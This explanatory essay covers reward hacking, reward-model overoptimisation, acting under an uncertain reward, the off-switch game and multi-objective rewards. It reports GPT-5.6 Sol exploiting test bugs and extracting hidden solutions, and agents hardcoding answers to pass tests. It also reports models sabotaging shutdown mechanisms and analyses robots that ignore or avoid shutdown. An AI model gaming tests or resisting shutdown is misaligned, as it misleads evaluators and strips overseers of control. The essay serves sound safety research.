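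A hackable reward does not always lead to hacking. The proxy that gives 0.9 for greeting is hackable, because it ranks constant greeting above carrying parcels for 80 per cent of the time and standing idle for the rest. But full training on it still produces the ideal robot. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a looser one, under which a proxy is hackable only if the policy that maximises it does worse on the true reward than an ordinary starting policy, such as typical human driving.

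### How far can a chatbot optimise a reward model?

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the true value rises and falls in language models. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy while tracking the gold model's score for its responses.

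They used both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n responses and the proxy picks one. To measure how far optimisation had moved the model, they used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ π(y) × log[π(y)/π₀(y)]

Here π₀(y) is the starting model's probability of giving response y, and π(y) is the probability after optimisation. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 3.6 for the best of 100. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score R followed these curves:

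- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constant α reflects the early gains, and β reflects how quickly the proxy's errors overtake them. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the best-of-n score peaks at d = 2, which means choosing from about 150 responses. It falls back to 0 at d = 4, or about 24 million responses. The team settled on the best-of-n formula using n up to 1,000, then tested its predictions for n up to 60,000.

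Independent normal errors cannot make the gold score fall, so Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer responses were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well after extra length stops helping. Larger proxies had a smaller β, and more training data also helped. Larger language models did not overoptimise more, though the team tried only two sizes. The experiment left out human labelling mistakes, because the gold model was correct by definition.

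### What have later measurements changed?

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for this curve in reinforcement learning also fits results from methods that learn from comparisons without a separate reward model.

Gao and colleagues had predicted that retraining the proxy on fresh data would help, but with diminishing returns. In their formula, splitting the same amount of optimisation into k rounds adds βd log k to the final score. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested retraining in simulations and found that overoptimisation shrank from round to round. The improvement began to level off after three rounds, and some overoptimisation always remained.

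Gao and colleagues had not found a simple rule for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the largest possible gain grows roughly as:

√(the smaller of log M and K)

They proved this for a simplified model in which the true values are independent and normal. They then tested how the peak score depends on M, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The formula fitted well, but for the smallest proxy an ordinary logarithm fitted almost equally well. Both curves rise slowly, which is discouraging for a developer who hopes to solve the problem with more labels. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only 40 per cent.

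A more accurate judge can produce a worse policy. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to write stories, using other language models as judges. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the gold model more often than judges that answered immediately, but the policies trained with the latter reached a higher peak in seven of eight matched comparisons.

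Training one reasoning judge raised its accuracy from 60.0 to 83.2 per cent. A policy trained with that judge peaked at a gold rating of 803, then fell to 501 by step 460. A policy trained with the original, less accurate judge peaked lower but scored 542 at the same step. A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of stories does not show how it will rate the unusual stories that a policy learns to write. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. The gold model was trained on Reddit votes and matched them only 79 per cent of the time.

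An outside benchmark, HealthBench, has confirmed the decline in medicine. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used it in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the study of written medical criteria that Gupta and Joshi cite. With the weak judge, the model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong judge, the score was still rising when training ended.

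### What does a penalty for change prevent?

Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to the KL divergence multiplied by a constant, λ. The policy that maximises the result has a simple form:

π(y) is proportional to π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/λ)

The parameter λ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the proxy reward overrates a response by 2 points, the error multiplies that response's odds by about 7 when λ is 1, and by about 22,000 when λ is 0.2. A strong penalty therefore limits the damage from moderate errors. It also keeps the model away from responses that the starting model would almost never give, where the reward model is least reliable.

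But the penalty applies equally to good and bad changes, and some bad changes increase it only slightly. If a bad habit already appears in one response in ten, making it appear in every response adds only 2.3 to the KL divergence, less than the 3.6 added by choosing the best of 100 responses.

Very large errors can let a policy hack the reward while departing even less from the starting model. Suppose the starting model gives a particular worthless response one time in a million, and the reward model overrates it by 10,000 points. A policy that gives this response one time in a thousand gains 10 points of average reward, with a KL divergence of only 0.006. Kwa and colleagues proved a general version for text generation, where the reward depends only on the finished text. If the starting model's rewards are heavy-tailed with a finite average, then for any average reward, however high, some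 policy reaches it with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. If true values are light-tailed, such a policy is hardly better than the starting model, though training might not find it.

They also proved that the true value rises without limit as the penalty weakens, provided that true values and errors are independent and light-tailed, true values have no upper limit and rewards are continuous. The two open reward models they examined looked mostly light-tailed. An automated search for high-scoring text found nothing that would add enough reward to outweigh the penalty. Using its best result 1 per cent of the time would add less than 0.03 points of reward, with a KL divergence of 13. They therefore suspect that the falls Gao and colleagues observed came from errors that were not independent of the true value.

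In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty worked like stopping training early. It let the model reach a higher proxy score for the same KL divergence, but not a measurably higher gold score, although they warn that this result may depend on the training settings. Aouad and colleagues' formula suggests that ten times as much preference data would justify increasing the KL divergence by about 2.3.

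A developer can also watch for signs that the model has stopped improving. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with the weak judge, the training reward kept rising long after real progress had stopped. The model's own probabilities were a better signal. The researchers had the model write responses with the criteria in view, then measured how likely it was to write the same responses without them. This likelihood peaked within 100 steps of the point at which a panel of stronger judges rated the model highest.

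### Goblins and hidden solutions

Two cases from 2026 show frontier models going wrong in different ways. In the first, ChatGPT began mentioning goblins, gremlins and similar creatures far too often. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that, by OpenAI's figures, mentions of "goblin" rose by 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI traced the habit to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality, where a reward meant to encourage a playful style also favoured creature metaphors. This personality produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

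The cause was imprecise evaluation. Nobody can measure playfulness exactly, and the reward's errors systematically favoured certain words. The habit also spread to responses without the Nerdy personality, probably because later training reused some of the rewarded text. OpenAI explains in *Where the goblins came from* that it retired the personality in March, removed the faulty reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5, which had started training before the company found the cause, mentioned goblins even more often.

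The second case involved plain loopholes. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, detected a higher rate of cheating on software tasks in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model exploited bugs in the test environment and extracted hidden solutions. It was clear what counted as solving a task, but the model could pass the tests without doing so. METR's evaluation does not show which training rewards had encouraged this behaviour. Similar behaviour is common, and MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes agents that write the expected answers directly into their programs to pass automated tests.

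The cheating also made GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities hard to measure. METR estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave an estimate of about 11.3 hours. Counting it as success raised the estimate to more than 270 hours, and METR considers neither figure reliable.

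## How should an agent act when its reward is uncertain?

Every agent in the previous section treated its proxy reward as exact, even when the designers knew it was a guess. An agent can instead keep a set of possible rewards, any of which might describe what people want. It then needs a rule for choosing between plans when those rewards rank the plans differently.

### Three decision rules

Suppose the hospital robot's designer does not know whether the manager cares more about speed or quiet during night deliveries. The robot has two possible rewards and three plans: drive straight past the wards (A), take a detour (B), or creep past the wards (D). The last column assumes a 30 per cent chance that speed matters most.

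| Plan | Value if speed matters most | Value if quiet matters most | Worst case | Largest regret | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5.1 |
| B | 3 | 8 | 3 | 7 | 6.5 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4.0 |

The worst-case rule picks D, the plan with the highest guaranteed value. Minimax regret compares each plan with the best plan for whichever reward turns out to be right. It picks A, which loses nothing if speed matters most and 5 points if quiet does, so its largest regret is 5, the lowest of the three. The expected-value rule needs probabilities. It picks B if the chance that speed matters most is 30 per cent, and would switch to A if that chance rose above 5/12, or about 42 per cent.

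Regan and Boutilier prefer minimax regret to the worst-case rule, which they consider too conservative. Under the worst-case rule, a single reward with low values can determine which plan is chosen, even if every plan does badly under it. The choice also depends on each reward's zero point, which is arbitrary. Adding 10 to every value in the quiet column does not change how the plans rank under that reward, but it changes the worst-case choice from D to A, while the regrets stay the same.

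If the robot minimises its largest regret, adding a plan it never picks can, oddly, reverse its choice between two others, much as green put red ahead of blue in the colour example. Suppose a fourth plan becomes available, worth 0 if speed matters most and 14 if quiet does. Plan A's largest regret rises to 11, so the robot switches from A to B, whose largest regret is still 7.

If the robot may randomize its choice, the worst-case rule no longer picks D. Instead it picks A with probability 5/12 and B otherwise, which gives an average of 5.9 under either reward, compared with 4 for D. Minimax regret picks A with probability 7/12 and B otherwise, which limits the average regret to 2.9.

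The rules also lead to different choices for the parcel robot if the right penalty for a breakage is between 20 and 30. Driving slowly earns 3.85 whatever the penalty, while driving fast earns between 3.50 and 4.40. Under the worst-case rule, the robot drives slowly, because 3.85 is more than 3.50. Under minimax regret, it drives fast, because driving fast earns at most 0.35 less than driving slowly, while driving slowly can earn up to 0.55 less than driving fast.

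### Asking only the questions that matter

Real problems have too many policies and possible rewards to list in a table. Regan and Boutilier assume that the designer can put an upper and a lower bound on the reward for each action in each state. Their algorithm then treats the choice of policy as a game against an adversary who picks the reward, and alternates between two steps:

1. Find the policy with the smallest largest regret against a short list of rewards.
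2. Search the whole set for the reward under which that policy has the most regret. If this regret is larger than any on the list, add the reward and return to step 1. Otherwise, stop.

In the night-delivery example, the list might start with only the speed reward. Step 1 picks plan A, which has no regret under that reward. Step 2 finds that A has a regret of 5 under the quiet reward and adds that reward to the list. Step 1 then finds the mixture with a regret of 2.9 under both rewards. Step 2 finds no reward that gives the mixture a higher regret, so the algorithm stops.

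The second step takes a lot of computation. Oh and Kim (2012) note in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* that computing the minimax regret policy is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Regan and Boutilier therefore also tried an approximation, whose average error on random problems was well under 10 per cent. Oh and Kim made a later algorithm by Regan and Boutilier orders of magnitude faster. Their method divides the possible rewards into regions, each with the same best policy throughout, and moves from each region to its neighbours.

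If the remaining regret is too high, the algorithm can ask the designer a yes-or-no question, such as "Is the reward for this action in this state at least 5?" The number is the midpoint of the current bounds, so either answer halves the range. A designer who finds the number hard to judge can instead compare two outcomes, one of them a gamble. To decide where to ask, the algorithm weights the width of each range by how often the current policy, or the adversary's best alternative, takes that action. Actions that neither policy takes get zero weight, so the algorithm doesn't ask about them.

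Regan and Boutilier tested this on 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each. On average, the algorithm needed fewer than 100 questions to find a policy that was provably the best, and fewer than 50 to find one that was nearly as good. The ranges still had 67.8 per cent of their original total width, so most of the uncertainty remained but no longer affected the choice of policy. In the server problem, which has 900 combinations of state and action, regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions about only 12 per cent or so of the combinations. When the algorithm followed the worst-case rule instead, its questions covered 68 per cent of them.

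The simulated users in these tests answered every question correctly, which real users would not. Regan and Boutilier also suggest treating "I'm not sure" as a sign that the reward is close to the figure in the question. That works if a manager is unsure because she is nearly indifferent, but if she finds the outcomes incomparable, it misrepresents her view as a near tie.

### When uncertainty changes nothing

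An agent that uses the expected-value rule may gain nothing from knowing that its reward is uncertain. Suppose it has possible rewards r₁, r₂ and so on, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and cannot learn anything more about which is right. Write d(s, a) for a policy's visit count for action a in state s, so that its return under reward rᵢ is the sum of d(s, a)rᵢ(s, a) over all states and actions. Its expected return over all the possible rewards is therefore:

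Σᵢ pᵢ Σ d(s, a)rᵢ(s, a) = Σ d(s, a) [Σᵢ pᵢrᵢ(s, a)]

The two sides contain the same terms in a different order. The expression in square brackets is a single number, the average reward for taking action a in state s. The agent therefore behaves exactly as if the designer had entered that average as the reward.

If the parcel robot's penalty is equally likely to be anywhere from 20 to 30, its average is 25, so the robot drives fast on every trip, just as it did when the designer entered 25 as a guess. Giving the robot a full record of the uncertainty doesn't change how it drives.

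*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes this equivalence as well known, but notes that it holds only if the agent cannot learn more about its reward. Suppose the parcel robot can ask for the exact penalty before its first trip. It will then drive slowly if the answer is above 26.1 and fast otherwise, which raises its expected return by about 0.07 a trip. This gain is small for one trip but adds up to 68 points over 1,000 trips, so the robot should ask even if the manager takes several minutes to reply.

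The result also doesn't apply to risk-averse agents. Such an agent might pick plan D, but for any average of the speed and quiet rewards, either A or B does better than D, so the agent cannot be maximising an average. A third possibility is for the agent to defer to someone who knows more.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied deference with a simple game. A robot considering an action has three choices. It can act at once, which bypasses human control. It can propose the action and wait for a person to allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0. The robot aims to maximise the value to the person, but only she knows what the action is worth.

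Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once has an expected value of:

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

If the person always decides correctly, she will allow the action when it is good and switch the robot off when it is bad. Deferring is then worth:

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot gains 4 points by leaving its off switch alone, because a person can then stop it from doing harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the person stops the action exactly when it would do harm, deferring to them is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

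If the person makes the wrong decision a fifth of the time, she blocks some good actions and allows some bad ones:

0.6 × 0.8 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.2 × (−10) = 4

Deferring is still worth twice as much as acting. This advantage depends on the human's decision being correlated with the action's value, so a robot has no reason to preserve a switch that lightning presses at random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also say that a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

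With these payoffs, acting is worth 10(2p − 1) and deferring is worth 10(p − e), where p is the robot's confidence that the action is good and e is the person's error rate. The robot should defer when p is between e and 1 − e, switch itself off when p is lower, and act when p is higher.

| Confidence that the action is good | Acting at once | Deferring to a person who is always right | Deferring to a person who errs a fifth of the time |
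|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 7.9 |

However, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) concludes that a robot that is very uncertain about its reward will defer to humans so often that it is not much use.

### Learning what to defer about

The robot in the off-switch game simply starts with a belief about the action's value. Benavoli and colleagues added the step in which it forms that belief. The person first sends the robot a set of her choices between options. The robot fits a statistical model to them, which gives each option an estimated utility and a measure of how uncertain the estimate is. It then compares a new option with the existing one, and either carries out the new option, does nothing or defers. They proved the following:

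| The person | The robot's estimate | Deferring |
|---|---|---|
| Always chooses correctly | Certain | As good as the best alternative |
| Always chooses correctly | Uncertain | Always optimal |
| Sometimes errs | Certain | Never optimal |
| Sometimes errs | Uncertain | Optimal if her knowledge is worth more than her errors cost |

If a robot is penalised for communicating, it never defers when it is certain, even to someone who is always right. An uncertain robot still defers if the benefit exceeds the penalty. In the example with 60 per cent confidence and a person who never errs, it would stop asking once the penalty for a question exceeded 4 points. Benavoli and colleagues therefore advise people who value their role as supervisors not to penalise the robot for sending messages. This could matter for commercial assistants, because developers have a reason to discourage products that keep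 interrupting their users.

Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned from 30 error-prone choices. One version kept only its single most probable estimate of the person's utility, much as an ordinary neural network does, and it never deferred. Three other versions measured their uncertainty with different degrees of accuracy but made broadly similar decisions. The researchers conclude that a rough measure of uncertainty is much better than none.

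The first result follows from the theorem, which rules out deferring for a robot that is certain and faces an error-prone person. The published percentages show how often each robot deferred, but not how much the person gained from it. The simulation also drew the person's utilities from the same kind of random process that the robots assumed, so it did not test what happens when a robot's assumptions are wrong. One such assumption is that she can rank every pair of options. If she must choose between options she cannot rank, she looks error-prone to the robot, and deferring to her seems less worthwhile.

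### Deference that wears off

A robot defers because it has something to learn, so its reason to defer fades as it learns. Suppose the robot with 60 per cent confidence proposes its action to the person who errs a fifth of the time, and she approves. By Bayes' rule, its confidence rises to:

(0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.86

The threshold for acting alone is 80 per cent, so after a single approval the robot will do better, by its own estimate, if it doesn't ask the next time the same action comes up. A robot that expected many repetitions might ask a few more times, because each answer would also improve its later decisions, but it would eventually stop too.

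This is not necessarily a fault. If the confidence of 86 per cent is justified, acting is worth 7.1 to the person and deferring only 6.6, because she might block a good action by mistake. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate about whether a robot's ignoring a mistaken shutdown order is a feature or a bug. Smitha Milli and her co-authors called it a feature in 2017. Carey (2017) called it a bug in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, out of concern that a robot's confidence could come from an error in its own design.

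In Carey's example, a safe action is worth 1, and a risky action is worth 2 or −50 with equal probability. Only the person knows which. In one robot out of ten, a programming error has flipped a sign, so the robot treats the risky action as worth either 2 or 54.

The faulty robot is uncertain too, but both values it considers are higher than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the person recommends. The robot is faulty in 5 per cent of cases, and the action is then worth −50, which lowers the average result by 2.5 points. The other 95 per cent of cases add at most 1.9 points to the average, so the person would be better off without the robot. A shutdown button does not help, because the faulty robot expects a worse result if it obeys.

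The theorem about the off-switch game does not apply here, because it assumes that the robot's beliefs are correct. Carey argues that designers would benefit from the theorem only if they got every relevant part of the prior and the reward model right, and that a shutdown button exists for the cases where they got something wrong. Milli et al. had proposed that a robot follow orders at first and check whether its model predicts them. Carey replies that this check only protects against the errors it can detect.

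Forcing the robot to obey the button makes the average outcome positive again, at 0.9. The person orders the safe action, which a working robot takes, and shuts down any robot that does something else. But the faulty robot will avoid the button if it can find a way to. Carey considers two remedies. A large reward for shutting down makes working robots shut down too. A reward that leaves the robot indifferent to shutdown works if avoiding the button makes the robot even slightly worse off, but fails if it makes the robot even slightly better off. Carey would rather rely on one small component that engineers can verify than on a complete and correct model of human values.

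Benavoli and colleagues also propose a safeguard for shutdown that doesn't depend on uncertainty. They would give shutdown instructions strict priority over every other goal, so that no amount of success at a task could justify disobeying one. They cite tests in which language models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. They concede that this priority is hard to learn from data on people's preferences. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), which reaches the same results about deference, leaves open whether designers could instead choose prior beliefs that favour deferring.

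### Treating the written reward as evidence

The robots described so far learn from people's choices. A robot can also learn from the reward function its designer wrote, if it treats that function as evidence about the goal rather than as the goal. Hadfield-Menell and others developed this idea in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017).

As *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains, the method assumes that designers tend to choose a reward that produces good behaviour in the environment where they test it. The robot works backwards from this. It considers many possible true rewards, and gives more probability to those under which the designer's formula would have led to good results during testing:

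P(true reward | written reward) ∝ P(written reward | true reward) × P(true reward)

*Inverse Reward Design* tests this on a grid called Lavaland. The training map is 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the written reward is +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. The robot must then cross a new map where 5 per cent of the squares are lava, which the designer forgot to mention. A robot that takes the formula literally has no reason to avoid these squares. Under the inverse method, a true reward that penalises lava heavily fits the evidence as well as one that ignores it, because the training map contained no lava. A risk-averse robot using this method therefore goes round the lava. This worked even when the robot had no label for lava and had to learn from indirect features.

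The aversion to risk is essential. If the possible rewards for lava are spread evenly between −10 and +10, their average is 0, and an expected-value robot will cross lava whenever that is the shorter route. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) uses this kind of average. The designer writes a separate reward for each of several environments, and the method combines them into a probability distribution over rewards and plans with the mean. This can correct a reward that works in one environment but not in another, but it doesn't make the robot especially cautious about things that none of those environments contained.

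*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists several ways to make a robot cautious, such as maximising the worst-case reward for each state or for the whole trip, or comparing each state with a familiar baseline. All of these methods can also make the robot avoid harmless things. A robot that avoids lava because it is unfamiliar will also avoid an unfamiliar carpet, and it may not move at all in a building where everything is unfamiliar.

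### Methods from 2026

More recent methods use uncertainty in different places. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, reduces the estimated value of an action when the evidence for it is unreliable:

J = μ / [1 + λ(ασₘ + βσₕ)]

Here μ is the average of five separate estimators' values for the action, σₘ measures how much those estimators disagree, and σₕ measures how much human annotators disagree about the action's reward. The constants α and β weight the two kinds of disagreement, and λ sets the overall strength of the discount. With λ at 2 and α and β at 0.5, an action with a μ of 8, a σₘ of 1 and a σₕ of 3 scores 1.6. An action with a μ of 4 and both σₘ and σₕ at 0.2 scores 2.9, so the agent prefers it.

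Singha tested this on grids with trap squares, which gave a high reward but harmed the true objective. On the largest grid, a standard algorithm visited the traps an average of 4,289.5 times in the last 100 rounds of training, compared with 274 for the new method. On a smaller grid, an agent that measured both kinds of uncertainty but did not discount for them visited traps almost as often as an ordinary one (13.5 visits against 16.2). With the discount, visits fell to about zero. This fits the result about average rewards, since an agent that measures its uncertainty but still maximises the average has no reason to change its behaviour.

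The new agent avoided traps but still did not do the task well. On the smaller grid, its average true return was −4.0, much better than the ordinary agent's −19.8 but still negative. The formula can also rank actions wrongly when values are negative, because dividing a loss makes it look smaller. An action with a value of −8 and the large disagreement above scores −1.6, so it ranks above an action with a value of −4 that everyone agrees about, which scores −2.9.

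*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) represents uncertainty inside the reward model. The model describes each response by a long list of features and multiplies the strength of each feature by a weight. The strengths and weights cannot be negative, and each has a probability distribution instead of a fixed value. The starting assumption is that most of them are close to zero, so a feature needs strong evidence to influence the score.

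One test used pairs of responses in which the worse one was deliberately made longer and better formatted. The correlation between a response's length and its score was 0.488 for a standard Bradley-Terry model and 0.123 for the new model. After training on 40,000 examples, the new model correctly predicted 74.2 per cent of preferences in fresh comparisons, against 68.8 per cent for the standard model. On one benchmark, it did as well with 1,000 training examples as the standard model with 20,000.

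Duan and colleagues then used a reward model of this type to train a chatbot. GPT-4.1, acting as a judge, preferred the trained chatbot's answers in 50 per cent of cases and the original's in 22 per cent. Two human experts who compared 50 pairs preferred the trained chatbot in 51 per cent of their verdicts and the original in 31 per cent. These figures show that the training helped, but not how much of the improvement came from the Bayesian part, because the comparison was with the chatbot before any of this training. The chatbot also still received one score for each response, so the method produces a better scalar but does not make the chatbot cautious about the scores that remain uncertain.

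*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses uncertainty to choose what to ask. Someone who shows a robot arm how to carry a cup of coffee may carefully avoid a laptop but pay little attention to how close the cup gets to people. The robot looks for signs in the demonstrations of what the person paid attention to. It keeps what it learned about the laptop, discards what it learned about people, and assumes that irrelevant objects such as an apple have almost no effect on the reward. It then shows the person pairs of movements that differ mainly in their distance from people, and asks which is better.

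In simulations, this method beat a standard way of choosing questions by 13.0 per cent after five questions and by 11.3 per cent after ten, averaged over 20 set-ups. The largest advantage in any set-up was 30.8 per cent. In a study with 12 people, the robot learned significantly more when it chose its questions this way, and still more when it also told people which feature to focus on. But in that study the researchers had given the robot the correct list of neglected features. In the simulations, where it had to work out the list itself, it sometimes discarded something the person had taught well and so started with a worse estimate.

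When only one feature was uncertain, an explanation telling the simulated person to focus on it helped at first, but results got worse as the questions continued. Answers based only on distance from people cannot show how to balance that distance against other goals. One participant was similarly unsure how much priority to give the feature the robot had named.

### Does the uncertainty cover the errors that matter?

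All these methods need the agent to be uncertain where its reward is wrong. Singha explicitly assumes that the expected size of the error is limited by the measured uncertainty. The experiment satisfies this assumption by design. One of the three simulated annotators scored the traps close to their true value, another consistently gave them a moderately attractive reward, and the third scored them erratically, so their disagreement marked where the traps were. If all three had overrated the traps by the same amount, σₕ would have been zero. In the earlier example, an overrated action with a value of 8 and a disagreement of only 0.2 on both measures would score 5.7, and the agent would choose it.

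Measuring uncertainty works best when the problem is a gap in the data. The Lavaland robot had no evidence about lava, which left many different rewards possible, and it could detect that uncertainty. Shared mistakes are harder to detect. If everyone who compares responses favours longer ones, the reward models trained on their labels will all overrate length, and more data will make them more confident. Carey's faulty robot is the extreme case because every reward it considers contains the same flipped sign.

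When an agent optimises strongly, even rare failures to detect reward errors matter. Suppose a chatbot writes 100 responses, the reward model greatly overrates 10 of them, and disagreement between several reward models has a 90 per cent chance of exposing each error. If the detections are independent, the chance that at least one overrated response goes undetected is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent. If one does, an agent that picks the highest-scoring response left will probably choose it. With 1,000 responses and 100 overrated ones, at least one is almost certain to go undetected. This is another case of the optimiser's curse, but here the agreement between reward models also makes the chosen response look reliable.

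Where a correct verifier exists, a developer can measure the coverage by counting how many of the reward model's confident judgments are wrong. The responses being judged have to come from the current agent, because training moves the agent towards whatever errors remain undetected.

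## Would a richer reward signal help?

The uncertain agents in the previous section considered many possible rewards, but each was still a single number. Designers can also change the signal itself by reporting each objective separately, putting the objectives in a strict order, or making the reward depend on the agent's stated confidence.

### Is one reward enough?

*Reward is Enough* (2021), by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, is the boldest defence of scalar reward. It goes further than Sutton's reward hypothesis, which was only about goals, and argues that maximising reward is enough to account for intelligence in animals and machines.

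Silver and his co-authors imagine an agent that earns +1 for every round pebble it collects. To collect many of them, it might have to recognise pebbles, find beaches, understand how tides move stones, drive vehicles and persuade people to help. The reward is trivial, but the agent has to learn about a complicated world to earn a lot of it. To the objection that most agents have several goals, they reply that a scalar can represent a weighted combination of objectives. They regard methods built for several objectives as specialised, and argue that a solution to the general problem will cover the special cases.

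Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reverse that last argument. A single reward is a list of rewards with one entry, so an agent that can handle lists can also handle a single reward, but the converse is not true. They agree that a scalar reward could produce some abilities, such as imitation and basic communication, but doubt that it accounts for abilities that consist of balancing competing aims, such as persuading someone now without losing their trust later.

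Vamplew and colleagues draw much of their evidence from biology. Animals have separate drives for food, water, company and the avoidance of pain, and the brain's valuation of food rises with hunger. The effect of hunger is weaker evidence than it looks, because a scalar reward for food can also rise with hunger if the state includes hunger. Evolution is an awkward case for both sides because it selects for one thing, reproduction, yet produced animals with many internal rewards. Vamplew and colleagues concede that an agent trained on a scalar might likewise develop several objectives, but argue that it would have to alter its own internal structure to do so, and that designers who already know the objectives may as well supply them.

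The two papers partly address different questions. The pebble example makes it plausible that a simple reward could produce a very capable agent. It does not help a designer who wants something other than pebbles, and Vamplew and colleagues point out that it closely resembles a well-known thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine uses up the world's resources to make paperclips. Describing a squirrel as maximising survival also does not tell a designer how to write a reward that would produce a squirrel.

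### What a weighted sum misses

Suppose the hospital robot serves an east ward and a west ward. In one day it can make ten deliveries to the east ward, ten to the west, or four to each, because crossing the building takes time. The designer combines the two delivery counts into a single reward using a weighted sum, with weight w on the east ward and 1 − w on the west.

| Plan | East | West | Score at w = 0.3 | Score at w = 0.5 | Score at w = 0.7 |
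|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All east | 10 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| All west | 0 | 10 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Split | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The split always scores 4. One of the other plans always scores at least 5, because 10w and 10(1 − w) add up to 10. So no choice of weights will make the robot serve both wards, even though no plan is worse than another on both counts. Adjusting the weights only switches the robot from serving one ward to serving the other as w crosses 0.5.

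A robot that tosses a coin each morning between all east and all west averages five deliveries to each ward, which beats the split on both. Whether that is better depends on what the hospital needs. If the wards are stocking up on paper towels, the average is what matters. If they need fresh medicine every day, the coin toss fails because one ward always gets none. The smaller daily total therefore averages 0, even though the smaller of the two averages is 5.

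A scalar can express the daily goal, as long as it isn't a weighted sum. The designer can record the day's deliveries in the state and give one point whenever the worse-served ward's total goes up. The split then earns 4 and the extremes earn nothing. The other goal, a high average for whichever ward has the lower average, causes real trouble. With equal weights, the coin toss only ties with going east every day, and with any other weights it loses. The objection to weighted sums is therefore sound, but it doesn't apply to every scalar.

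Separate rewards also make it easier for an agent to adapt when circumstances change. With equal weights, a robot that stores only scalar values has values of 5, 5 and 4 for its three plans. If the east ward closes for repairs, it cannot tell which of the two plans valued at 5 to avoid, and has to learn again. A robot that stored the separate rewards, (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), can switch plans at once. Vamplew and colleagues propose a cycle based on this, in which the agent learns a set of policies suited to different priorities, a person or a rule selects one, and an overseer reviews the results and changes the selection if necessary, often without retraining. The agent can also explain a bad decision by reporting the trade-off it made, whereas a scalar agent can report only that its action had the highest value.

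Keeping the numbers separate, though, only postpones the decision about how to weigh them, as a list of Pareto-optimal options does. It also doesn't correct a wrong number. If the scanner misses half the broken parcels, the breakage score will be wrong even if it is kept separate. An objective that nobody thought of will still be missing too. Vamplew and colleagues describe a parrot that gets loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. They want the system to detect that it is uncertain about the right trade-off and to call a person or shut down. That would need a measure of uncertainty as well as a list of objectives, and it works only if the system treats the parrot's safety as relevant.

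### Strict priorities

Some people would reject any rate of exchange between certain objectives. A hospital might insist that its robot never accept a greater risk to patients in return for faster deliveries. This preference violates the continuity axiom, so no scalar reward can represent it fully. In 1954 Melvin Hausner proved that preferences satisfying the other three axioms can be represented by giving each outcome a list of numbers instead of a single utility. The lists are compared in lexicographic order, like words in a dictionary, so the second number matters only when the first numbers are exactly equal.

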